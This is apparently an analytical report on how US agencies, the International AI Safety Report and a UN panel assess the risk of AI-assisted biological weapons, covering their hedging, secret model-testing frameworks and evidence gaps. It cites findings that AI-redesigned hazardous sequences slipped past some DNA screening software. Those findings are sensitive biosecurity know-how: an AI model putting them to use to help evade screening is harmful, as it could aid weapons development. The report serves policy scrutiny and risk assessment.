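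The Annual Threat Assessment would be the obvious place for the US government to publish a scaled judgment on the likelihood of an AI-assisted biological attack. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes the assessment on behalf of all US intelligence agencies, which, unlike the Homeland Security office, have to follow the directive on probability words.

The latest edition came out on 18 March 2026, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). AI is a major theme, but Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) highlights its use in combat and economic competition, and notes that the agencies left out disinformation.

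The emphasis on combat and competition suggests that the agencies were thinking mainly about rival states, whereas Biden's 2023 question was about misuse of AI by anyone. Growing official concern about AI in general is also poor evidence of how agencies judge biological risk. An agency could rank AI among its top threats because of Chinese military research and still think an AI-assisted biological attack very unlikely.

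### The framework that the White House did not release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their most capable models before release. On 3 August, the White House announced that the framework was finished and would not be published.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a public order, requires officials to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It does not mention biology. The director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in signals intelligence and computer security, decides which models qualify. Companies can then give the government access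 for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence.

The framework may have nothing to do with biological weapons, though people who attended briefings described a broader scope. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks", and that it does not clearly define either term. A model that helps people make biological weapons would surely be a national security risk in the ordinary sense, but it is not clear from public reports whether the government tests for this under the framework.

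Axios reported that during the review, companies would limit their employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Several parts of the administration would take part. Officials asked companies for versions close to the one they planned to release. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while companies that were not invited to the meetings had to guess.

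The framework excluded open models at first. This would be a large gap for biology, because developers have released most biological AI tools openly, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. According to the Center for AI Safety, WIRED reported on 12 August that the White House planned to add open-weight models once they reached the frontier. A specialised biological tool might still never qualify, since it can be very good at designing proteins without being at the frontier in anything else.

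### What secrecy does to outside scrutiny

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass, and biology questions might themselves help someone who wants to cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute also keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret, but it publishes enough about its results for outsiders to dispute them.

The White House has withheld much more, including the tests and the threshold, which are classified. The framework is unclassified, but *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that unclassified material was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know which models the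 framework covers or which trusted partners will get early access.

Outsiders therefore cannot learn anything from the government's decisions. If a company releases a powerful new model and officials do not object, they may have tested its knowledge of biology and found it harmless. They may also have found it dangerous but considered the company's safeguards good enough, tested only its hacking ability, or never received it, since the framework is voluntary. Outsiders cannot distinguish between these cases. If someone later misused the model, nobody without a clearance could tell whether the government had misjudged the risk or never assessed it.

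The government can check its own record even when its forecasts are secret. The study of Canadian intelligence forecasts used numbers from internal drafts that the public had never seen. An agency could keep the same kind of record on AI and let a few researchers with security clearances score it, but there is little reason to expect this without outside pressure.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, also used to publish reports on its tests of leading models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days, the Commerce Department took down a web page about its testing agreements in May, and the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported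 that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reported ban (*CAISI Letter*, Budd, 2026).

The ban also affects the National Academies' triggers. The committee had wanted the same institute, together with the Department of Defense, to watch for new capabilities such as virus design. If CAISI did reassess the danger after the phage work, the ban would make it harder for the public to find out, and biologists outside government could not point out mistakes in the reasoning. The committee's claim about viruses was partly wrong, but because it was published, anyone could compare it with the new result and see which part.

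The White House faced pressure from both left and right to release the framework. The Center for AI Safety reported that Senate Democrats called for a public framework on 3 August and that the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request two days later. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

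Five days later, in response to a different request, the government handed over 132 pages to Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group that had asked for the records and sued. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, by the AI critic and cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), describes the framework as "very partly" revealed. The government could say in one sentence whether the reviewers test for biological risks at all, without giving an attacker anything useful.

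## How did the International AI Safety Report change between editions?

Few official bodies have publicly assessed AI and biology more than once. The main exception is the International AI Safety Report, an expert report that governments agreed to at the Bletchley summit. It covered the subject four times between May 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, its claims about what AI can do became much stronger, while its verdict on whether AI helps people make weapons changed much less. It never gave a probability of a biological attack.

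The interim edition, published as *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), covered biology in just over two pages. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, had nine pages on biological and chemical attacks. The report's leaders then added shorter Key Updates because they decided that one volume a year could not keep up with the field, as they explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The first update appeared on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025). In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues covered biological and chemical attacks in seven pages of the second full edition.

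The table leaves out the Second Key Update, which the UK government published in November 2025, because it covers safeguards and risk management. No further edition or update seems to have appeared as of early December 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), but that panel is a separate body with its own report.

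| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | First Key Update, October 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline claim | AI systems "do not present a clear current threat" | AI is "lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons development" | AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | AI "can provide detailed information relevant to developing biological and chemical weapons" |
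| What AI can do | "some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments" | Write instructions that "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD" | Solve virology lab problems "better than 94% of tested subject experts" | "match or exceed expert performance on many benchmarks" |
| Real-world uplift | Studies "do not provide clear evidence" of it | "practical utility for novices remains uncertain" | "still significant debate" about help to realistic attackers | "evidence of real-world uplift is mixed" |
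| Material barriers | "Access to information alone is insufficient" | "substantial expertise and resources remain necessary barriers" | Some skills that served as barriers "may become more diffused" | "difficult to assess" how far they still constrain people |
| Main evidence gap | "insufficient publicly available research" on near-term uplift, such as help with lab work | "lack of transparency and consistency in safety evaluations" | "many studies lacking peer-review or independent replication" | "translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates" |

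### What AI can do

The May 2024 interim report said the most advanced models had some ability to plan and troubleshoot experiments, but it called the ways they might help an attacker speculative. The leading models at the time included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, accounts for much of the change by January 2025. The first full *International AI Safety Report* relied heavily on the company's own tests of the model. Evaluators rated o1's plans above those of experts with PhDs 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. Accuracy at finding errors in lab plans rose from 57% to 73%.

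These results are striking, but a grader can prefer instructions that would fail in the laboratory. o1 also left out crucial safety details, such as when to wear protective equipment. OpenAI did not test whether the model helped novices, though the headline claim in January was that AI was lowering barriers for "both novices and experts". The claim about novices rested on other tests, in which they developed plans faster with language models than with the internet alone.

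Work on the report ended on 5 December 2024, eight weeks before publication. In those weeks, OpenAI announced early results from a stronger model, o3. Bengio wrote in an added note that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written, and that there was not yet information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

The note was well judged, because the best-known figure in the next two documents came from o3, which outperformed 94% of the experts on a test of troubleshooting virology procedures. The First Key Update gives the figure in October 2025, and Bengio and colleagues repeat it four months later. The figure ranks o3 against experts and does not show what share of the questions it got right.

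By February 2026, the claim no longer depended on a single model or test. Bengio and colleagues cited "many benchmarks" on which AI had matched or surpassed experts. The results in their main chart come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so developers were still supplying much of the evidence. The virology study is an exception, as it lacks the asterisk that the writers use to mark sources from AI companies.

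Part of the apparent growth comes from what the reports counted as general-purpose AI. The interim report treated protein-design programs as narrow tools, although its definition of general-purpose AI already allowed for broad models in fields such as structural biology. It stated that general-purpose AI trained on biological data had not yet outperformed the narrow tools.

Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* counted AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins, DNA and other molecules, as general-purpose. It argued that even the older AlphaFold 2 qualified because people had adapted it to many tasks, though it acknowledged a substantial debate about where to draw the line. AlphaFold 3 was new and more accurate, but when the report said that general-purpose AI had gained biological abilities, it was also applying the term to more biological models than before.

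The 2024 edition (Bengio, 2024) said only that specialised tools were often widely available, while the 2026 edition (Bengio et al., 2026) gave figures. It cited a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about 14% of the highest-performing tools. Another study found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools. These new figures are much stronger evidence about who can obtain the tools than about who could do anything dangerous with them.

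### Whether AI helps people

In May 2024, Bengio called the evidence on uplift "mixed". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues used the same word.

The evidence behind the word had changed, though. The few studies available in 2024 tested whether people could find information more easily with a chatbot than with the internet alone, and they showed no clear advantage. Bengio also doubted whether statistical significance was the right test for such studies. A small study can miss a real effect, so "no significant difference" may mean only that the researchers tested too few people.

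By 2026 one study, published by Anthropic, had found that AI without the usual safeguards helped substantially with proxy tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials had mostly found small effects or none. Bengio and colleagues gave reasons to discount those trials: they were small, their participants may have been unrepresentative, and the models they tested were soon out of date. They concluded that AI might provide substantially more help than the internet, but that larger studies would have to confirm it.

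The International AI Safety Report raised its assessment of uplift from "no clear evidence" to "some evidence, not yet confirmed". New evidence caused this change, but most of it came from a single company's study. The label "real-world uplift study" could also mislead, since the tasks were still proxies.

The First Key Update, published in October 2025, is harder to place in this sequence because its summary and main text differ. It says in its biology section that AI "could soon" help users develop weapons, and it describes the evidence as "limited and contested". In the summary box a page earlier, it says that AI capabilities are already "uplifting both biological and cyber threats". An official who read only the box would think the experts had settled a question that the biology section leaves open.

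The section is closer to the evidence and more cautious than the January headline that AI was already lowering barriers. The wording therefore did not grow steadily stronger from one document to the next. The October document noted missing peer review and replication, and may simply have been more careful about what it could support.

### How much the barriers count

The first two editions stated as their own view that a good plan is only part of making a weapon. The 2024 edition said that attackers must also make, weaponise and deliver the biological agent, which has historically taken specialised expertise and hands-on skill. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* added that even some state weapons programmes had failed at production and delivery. A novice with a good plan might therefore still be unable to carry it out.

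The January edition also described weaknesses in these barriers. It reported that AI could in some cases help people get around controls on dangerous materials, and that some of the software DNA companies use to screen orders missed a large proportion of hazardous sequences that AI tools had redesigned. The study that found this weakness also found that updated software detected about 97% of the redesigned sequences. Companies and governments therefore have some control over whether the barriers get weaker or stronger.

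By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues no longer said in their own voice that practical barriers held novices back. They wrote instead that "some experts argue" that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still pose significant challenges for novices, while "some experts" think AI makes developing these weapons somewhat easier than internet access alone does. In the executive summary, they wrote that it was difficult to assess how far material barriers still held people back.

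The January 2025 International AI Safety Report said that substantial barriers remained. The edition a year later attributed that view to experts and said it was hard to measure whether they were right. This is one of the largest changes between the editions, though it is easy to miss.

By the later edition, there was new evidence that models could give the kind of troubleshooting advice that people used to need from an experienced colleague. That could justify less confidence in expertise as a barrier. It is a weaker reason to doubt regulated materials as a barrier, and the later wording does not rest on any new finding that equipment or materials had become easier to get. On that point, the change looks like caution about an unmeasured claim.

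### What nobody could rule out

One phrase recurs through the series, and its use shows how the concern moved closer to the present.

Between May 2024 and February 2026, the uncertainty about large-scale risks shifted from future AI systems to models already in use. In May 2024, Bengio wrote that future large-scale threats were "hard to rule out". The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that developers had released models after they "could not exclude" that the models might help novices develop weapons.

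But the outcome in doubt had also changed, from large-scale harm in the first two statements to meaningful help for a novice in the third, which is a much lower threshold. A model could help a novice with several steps of a process that the novice would never finish. Readers who treat the three statements as a single trend will overestimate how far the experts' view of catastrophic risk moved.

The third statement also came from developers' decisions. The International AI Safety Report recorded those decisions but did not independently conclude that the models could provide such help. The decisions are nonetheless prominent in the 2026 edition, appearing in the executive summary, in the list of key developments and at the start of the biology section.

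### What the writers did not know

The changes in the evidence gaps between editions are more informative than the changes in the headline findings. In 2024, nobody had tested whether AI helped people with practical laboratory tasks, and the 2024 International AI Safety Report said there was too little public research to assess whether near-term advances would. It left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons for lack of scientific work.

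By January 2025 there were more tests, but they were hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report* noted that studies set different cutoffs for "novice" and "expert", and that some did not define the terms. If one company finds that its model helps "novices" and another finds that its model does not, the difference may be in the volunteers rather than in the models' capabilities.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put a different problem first, that of estimating risk from what a model can do. They gave several reasons why this is difficult. Studies of people doing weapons-related work are rare, expensive and legally constrained. Companies report their results in varying detail or withhold them. Researchers usually test one tool at a time, although an attacker could combine several. Bengio and colleagues did not know whether the tests overstated or understated the danger.

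In 2024 the experts lacked measurements of AI. By 2026 they had many, which is some progress, but they could not say what most of them implied for an attack. A higher score on another knowledge test would do little to help answer that question.

The question about laboratory work was still open at the end of the period. Bengio and colleagues noted that an AI industry group had helped fund another trial with novices, but its results were not yet available. They used evidence published before December 2025, so their assessment excludes any later results from the trial. By December 2026, every model they had assessed was at least a year old.

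### The change of scope

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues dropped the earlier sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid repeating the work of the UN panel.

Biology was one of 13 risks with their own sections in January 2025 and one of eight in February 2026. It therefore makes up a larger share of the report, which may affect readers' impressions even if the experts' concern stayed the same. The narrower scope does not explain the new wording on biology, since all the full editions covered it.

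The addition of chemistry matters more for comparing the texts. The interim report and the section in the October update cover only biology, while the January 2025 and February 2026 headlines cover both biological and chemical weapons. A sentence about "biological and chemical weapons" may rest mainly on evidence about one of the two. Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had paid less attention to chemical risks, which suggests that most of the evidence here is about biology.

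### Forecasts of AI, but not of attacks

The International AI Safety Report came to include a wider range of numerical forecasts. The 2024 edition mostly projected the resources going into AI. It estimated that, if trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the largest models of 2023. The 2026 edition added forecasts of what AI would be able to do, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probability estimates from experts and skilled amateurs.

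The experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of a set of undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027. They gave the same chance of reaching 75% by 2030. AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. "Superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, gave this an 8% chance.

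These forecasts are hard to evaluate. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so a single one cannot show whether the forecaster is any good, and "the next few years" has no definite end date. Still, readers can see from the numbers how far two groups of forecasters disagree, which they cannot do from anything in the biology section.

The edition also contains a projection that outsiders can already compare with events. In late 2025, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, with a success rate of about 80%, and the length of such tasks had been doubling every seven months. A year later, the trend would give

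30 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 98 minutes.

Bengio and colleagues expected the trend to continue, reaching tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. By December 2026, the strongest models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The comparison is rough because they may not have reached the 80% success rate used in the forecast, but progress seems to have been well ahead of the trend.

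Bengio and colleagues accompany the forecasts with four scenarios for 2030 developed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates in these scenarios. Bengio and colleagues describe all four as plausible but don't give any of them a probability. The first scenario, in which AI gains little after 2025, looked wrong within a year.

None of these forecasts is about biological attacks. If AI's abilities improve faster than expected, that would be a reason to update the capability claims sooner, but the edition gives no initial probability of an attack that could be adjusted.

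The First Key Update gives a likelihood for a cyber risk, but its biology section, a page earlier, gives neither a likelihood nor a confidence rating. On cyber risk, it repeats a forecast from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make cyber attacks more effective by 2027. It adds the yardstick's range of 95–100%, but mislabels this likelihood as "confidence".

Biological attacks are harder to forecast than mathematics scores or cyber attacks, but the report's lack of a likelihood estimate for them still matters for its own purposes. In 2024, Bengio defined risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues hoped that a clear understanding of the risks would let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". To do that for biological attacks, a government would have to find a likelihood estimate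 elsewhere.

### Did the experts grow more alarmed?

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), an article by a University of Virginia researcher, compares the 2025 and 2026 editions and finds "a fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* says the 2026 edition found increasing and emerging concerns, including biological weapons.

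Bengio and colleagues wrote in their list of key developments that scientific advances had "heightened concerns" about biological weapons, but they did not specify whose concerns. The 2024 edition stated that AI posed no clear current threat. That statement was gone by January 2025 and did not return.

Inside Privacy's legal commentary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, instead stresses the "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI's new abilities add to real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making weapons. On this reading, the experts learned much more about AI than about attacks.

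The second reading fits the text better. Across the table, the entries on capability change completely, while the first and last entries on uplift are both uncertain. The two readings differ most on the 2026 edition, where the case for growing alarm is weakest. The tone changed most a year earlier, between the interim report and the first full edition, when o1 appeared. The January 2025 edition already mentioned novices in its headline, although the published tests of novices covered planning and not laboratory work.

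The changes went beyond the capability claims. The experts also became less willing to vouch for the barriers, and they had at least one study that found substantial uplift. Both of these give some reason to think an attack has become more likely than it was in 2024. The size of any increase is unknown, and a small increase in a very low probability could still leave it very low.

The 2024 edition also had little evidence for its finding of "no clear threat". It relied on a handful of studies, none of which had tested practical laboratory work, and said in the same passage that future threats were hard to assess. The finding mostly reflected a lack of research, so some of the alarm in later editions corrects an impression of safety that the early evidence could not have supported.

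## Why do international scientific panels hedge?

Political pressure is a poor explanation for the vague wording on biological attacks in Bengio et al. (2026), because no government had the power to change the text. Climate scientists write under much closer political control and still publish ratings of likelihood and confidence.

### How the safety report gets written

Yoshua Bengio, as Chair, makes the final decision on who writes the reports in the series. A Secretariat recruits the writers and advises on whom to choose, under procedures set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. For the 2026 edition, the Secretariat's staff came from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. More than 30 people wrote the text, under two lead writers and three chapter leads.

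Outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to three groups:

- an Expert Advisory Panel of people nominated by governments and international organisations
- a group of senior researchers
- representatives of companies and civil society

The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose tests supply much of the evidence on biology, so these firms commented on how the writers described that evidence. Bengio and colleagues considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". Under the procedures, the Chair and the Secretariat should seek consensus in a dispute, but the advisory panel provided "technical feedback only", and the writers kept full discretion over the content.

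Governments can nominate researchers rather than diplomats. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

The United States had no nominee on the 2026 panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists one nominee each from 29 other nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. They gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether they disliked the content or were pulling out of international agreements, as they did elsewhere that January. The US absence probably had little effect on the text, because researchers at American universities helped to write it and American companies reviewed it.

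### How the IPCC does it

In the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, scientists write the long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. But government delegates go through the short summary for policymakers line by line at a meeting with the authors. Because every sentence needs consensus, a government can get one softened or dropped. It should not be able to add a finding that the science does not support, because the authors are there to stop changes that contradict the chapters.

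IPCC authors also follow written guidance on uncertainty, which sets terms for evidence, agreement, confidence and likelihood. Bengio and colleagues define no scale of likelihood or confidence in their biology section. They use "likely" and "probably" there only when discussing countermeasures, not the chance of an attack. For example, they call AI-assisted work on vaccines, drugs and pathogen detection "likely a key mitigation strategy".

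The comparison is a bit unfair to the AI report, since climate scientists have decades of measurements. IPCC authors following their own guidance would probably not give a likelihood for an AI-assisted biological attack either, but they would have to rate how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed about it. The AI report gives neither rating.

### Five hedged statements

Writers may hedge because experts disagree, because nobody has the data, or just to avoid being wrong. Readers learn something from the first two kinds of hedge. The 2026 biology section contains all three kinds.

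| Statement by Bengio and colleagues | What it commits them to | What would count against it | Reason for the hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems "may also assist threat actors in creating biological and chemical weapons" | The chance is above zero | Almost nothing | Avoids a commitment |
| "Some experts argue" that the remaining barriers "still pose significant challenges for novices" | Such experts exist | Finding that nobody holds this view | Presented as disagreement |
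| There is "ongoing debate" about whether AI mainly helps people with expertise or novices | Informed people give different answers | Finding that nearly all of them agree | Real disagreement |
| Studies suggest AI can give "substantially more" help than the internet, but "larger studies are needed" | Results so far point to a large effect | A large trial that finds little or no effect | Missing data |
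| "Substantial uncertainty remains" about "how much AI systems increase" the overall risk | Nobody can yet give a good estimate | A well-supported estimate | Missing data |

The first statement is the weakest. It has seven citations, but "may" would have been just as correct with none. Readers have to look up the sources to find out whether they point to a small problem or a large one.

The second view is compatible with that of the experts who think AI makes these weapons "somewhat easier" to develop, although the two look like sides of a dispute. A task can become somewhat easier and still be far too hard for most people. If the panel believed that AI probably removes some obstacles for novices and leaves others in place, saying so would have been more informative. Instead, it attributed each half to "some experts", which let it avoid making that judgment itself.

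Experts disagree about whether novices or trained people gain most from AI, and the answer affects policy. If novices gain most, the safeguards on popular chatbots matter a great deal. If trained people do, officials should worry more about specialised tools and about groups that already have a laboratory. The assessment doesn't report how many experts take each side, or what evidence would change their minds.

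The fourth statement is the best of the five because it gives the direction of the evidence, the reason for doubting it, and the kind of study that would help.

The last one assumes that AI increases the risk, because it refers to "how much" AI does so. The writers may not have intended to commit to that. In the summary at the start of the same section, they wrote that it was uncertain "how these capabilities affect risk in practice", which leaves open whether there is any increase at all. An official could give a different impression of the experts' conclusions depending on which sentence they quoted. If each main finding had required a rating, the writers would probably have noticed the mismatch, because they would have had to decide which claim they were rating.

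Bengio and colleagues did not hedge everywhere. On the danger of AI systems escaping human control, they wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", a claim that a single serious incident could disprove. On cyber attacks, they included a table judging whether AI contributed to the recent trend in each type of threat. They could do this because security companies report on real attacks, whereas secrecy and legal limits had kept the evidence on biology thin. Missing data therefore explains much of the hedging in the biology section, but not why they used "may" for a claim with seven sources.

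### The UN panel

Governments choose the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI but do not approve its text. These rules are closer to those of the safety report than to those of the IPCC, although *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (United Nations University, 2025) notes that the panel is often compared to the IPCC.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) calls for one summary report a year that brings together existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can also publish shorter briefs on single topics.

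The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US also objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. Two of the members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are nonetheless from the United States.

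At the same meeting, the UK's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

The members had only three months between their first meeting and the preliminary report of July 2026. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments had wanted the UN's role limited to administrative and logistical support. The people who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content. Wider consultation with outside experts was to come after publication.

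The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". They don't explain in the report how they settled disagreements, and they don't mark the findings that some of them rejected, so readers can't tell whether any members thought the sentence about biology was too strong.

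Readers also cannot easily check whether a member had a financial reason to prefer softer or stronger wording. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* asked the panel to disclose each member's interests individually. The IPCC is less open than that, since its experts declare their interests confidentially and a standing committee reviews the declarations.

### What the UN panel wrote about biology

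The preliminary report has very little on biological threats. The chapter on security contains no main finding about them. In a box about hacking, the members mention "potential assistance for private actors in the proliferation of biological or other threats". The executive summary lists biotechnology among the fields in which AI "may allow" novices to do harm.

The panel's fullest statement is in a list of subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The panel wrote that, according to studies, AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making and using engineered biological agents. It added that the actual extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic, "remain poorly understood".

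The first half of that statement is surprisingly firm. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and five months earlier he and his co-writers had called the evidence on real-world uplift "mixed". The panel cites no study for the claim, although its report has 386 references. "Lowering the expertise threshold" could mean only that AI answers questions that once required an expert, and there is good evidence for that. But the panel refers to "developing and deploying" an agent, which also takes practical work that the published trials had hardly tested.

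The panel was probably too confident about the trend and reasonably cautious about its consequences. It defines no scale of likelihood or confidence with which it could have rated the two separately. It also does not name biology among the topics for future briefs, though that list is open-ended.

The members handled uncertainty better in economics, where they showed both the size of the disagreement and its cause. They reported forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity that range from under 1% over ten years to far larger effects. They also explained that the experts in one large survey differed mostly over how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less over whether AI would advance. The panel could report this because other researchers had already asked the experts for numbers.

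### The case for hedging

Confident statements based on little evidence are often wrong. More hedging would have improved the US National Academies' statement that no available tool could design a virus, and the 2024 safety report's finding of no clear current threat.

International panels also write for readers who share neither a language nor a tradition of intelligence assessment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its executive summary in six languages. "Likely" means different things to British, American and climate experts even when they all write in English, and translation adds another chance of error. Panels therefore have good reason to be careful with probability words, but they could avoid the translation problem by using percentages.

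Numbers can mislead too, because newspapers might repeat a panel's figure without mentioning that it came from a dozen people's guesses. Some experts may feel unable to give even a wide range, and a panel shouldn't invent an estimate for them.

### The case against

The main objection is that a statement which cannot be wrong also gives no help with a decision. Suppose that a safeguard costs £10 million a year and would prevent an attack that would do £10 billion of damage. Looking only at the money, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of the attack is above

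10 million / 10 billion = 0.001,

or 0.1%. "AI may assist threat actors" is true on both sides of that line. Even "somewhere between 0.5% and 5%" would settle the question, although it is a very imprecise estimate.

Both panels warn governments of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may be a mistake and waiting for proof may be too late. This describes the problem fairly, but a government that has to act before there is proof depends on expert judgment, which the panels mostly decline to give on biological attacks.

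Another objection is that a shared text can hide who thinks what. Imagine ten experts, six of whom put the chance of some event at 1% and four at 30%. Their average is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30% = 12.6%,

which none of them believes. Ten experts who all thought the chance was about 12.6% would produce the same average. "Substantial uncertainty remains" would describe either group. With the first group, though, the obvious next step is to find out what the four know or assume that the six do not.

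Responsibility for the text is also shared among many people. According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or any individual writer, even though the Chair has ultimate responsibility for it. This is normal for a report with many authors, but it means nobody's reputation depends on a particular sentence about biology. An intelligence analyst who has to defend each forecast to a manager has a stronger reason to choose words carefully.

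### Votes, dissents and ratings

Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an Advisory Council that would aim for consensus but could change the report's wording, or approve the whole report, by a two-thirds majority. It also provided for notes of dissenting opinions.

Voting would probably reduce the hedging. Strict consensus lets the most cautious person hold out for "may". With a two-thirds rule, the majority can choose a stronger word and the others can explain in a note why they disagree. But the council could also vote to weaken a finding, and because it was meant partly to win political support, some of its votes might well be political. Dissenting notes don't carry that risk, and either panel could adopt them without voting.

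A panel could also borrow the IPCC's ratings without its system of government approval. It would label each main finding with the amount of evidence and the level of agreement. Based on the evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite, it might assign "robust evidence, high agreement" to the finding that AI can supply information relevant to weapons. It would assign "limited evidence" and at best "medium agreement" to the finding that AI gives novices substantially more practical help than the internet does. Readers currently have to infer this difference in support from the choice of verbs.

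There are reasonable objections to adopting the IPCC's scales. IPCC authors have applied them inconsistently, and writers new to them would probably do worse. In a small field, high agreement may only show that a few companies use similar tests. Ratings would go out of date as new models appeared, though no faster than the statements they rate. Most seriously, a hurried reader could take "low confidence" to mean "low risk", when it means that the experts don't know. Separate labels for evidence and agreement make that mistake less likely, because readers are unlikely to take "limited evidence" to mean that the risk is low.

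The labels are worth trying despite these problems, mainly because they take little effort. The safety report already marks every source from an AI company with an asterisk, which gives readers information about the quality of the evidence in very little space. The UN panel has an even stronger reason to try them, since its members describe its mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. It could start with its one full sentence on biology, which would need a different rating for each half.

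## What evidence do the official conclusions rest on?

Most of the public evidence behind the official conclusions concerns what AI models know, or how well volunteers do on written and computer-based tasks when using them. Only one sizeable published trial has tested volunteers in a laboratory, and AI made no clear difference on its main measure. Evidence about people who might want to carry out an attack is mostly secret, apart from one company's account of its own users.

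| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge benchmarks | Whether a model answers hard questions correctly | Whether a person could act on the answers |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether a skilled person can get dangerous help from a model | Whether a novice could, or would notice a wrong answer |
| Uplift trials | Whether people do better at a task with AI than without it | Whether they could finish a whole project, or would want to |
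| Surveys of biological AI tools | How many tools exist, who can get them and which have safeguards | How much a tool helps a real project |
| Reports of observed misuse | What some real users ask for | How many others go unseen, and often what the users intend |
| Classified intelligence | What particular groups and states want and are doing | Anything that outsiders can check |

### What the benchmarks measure

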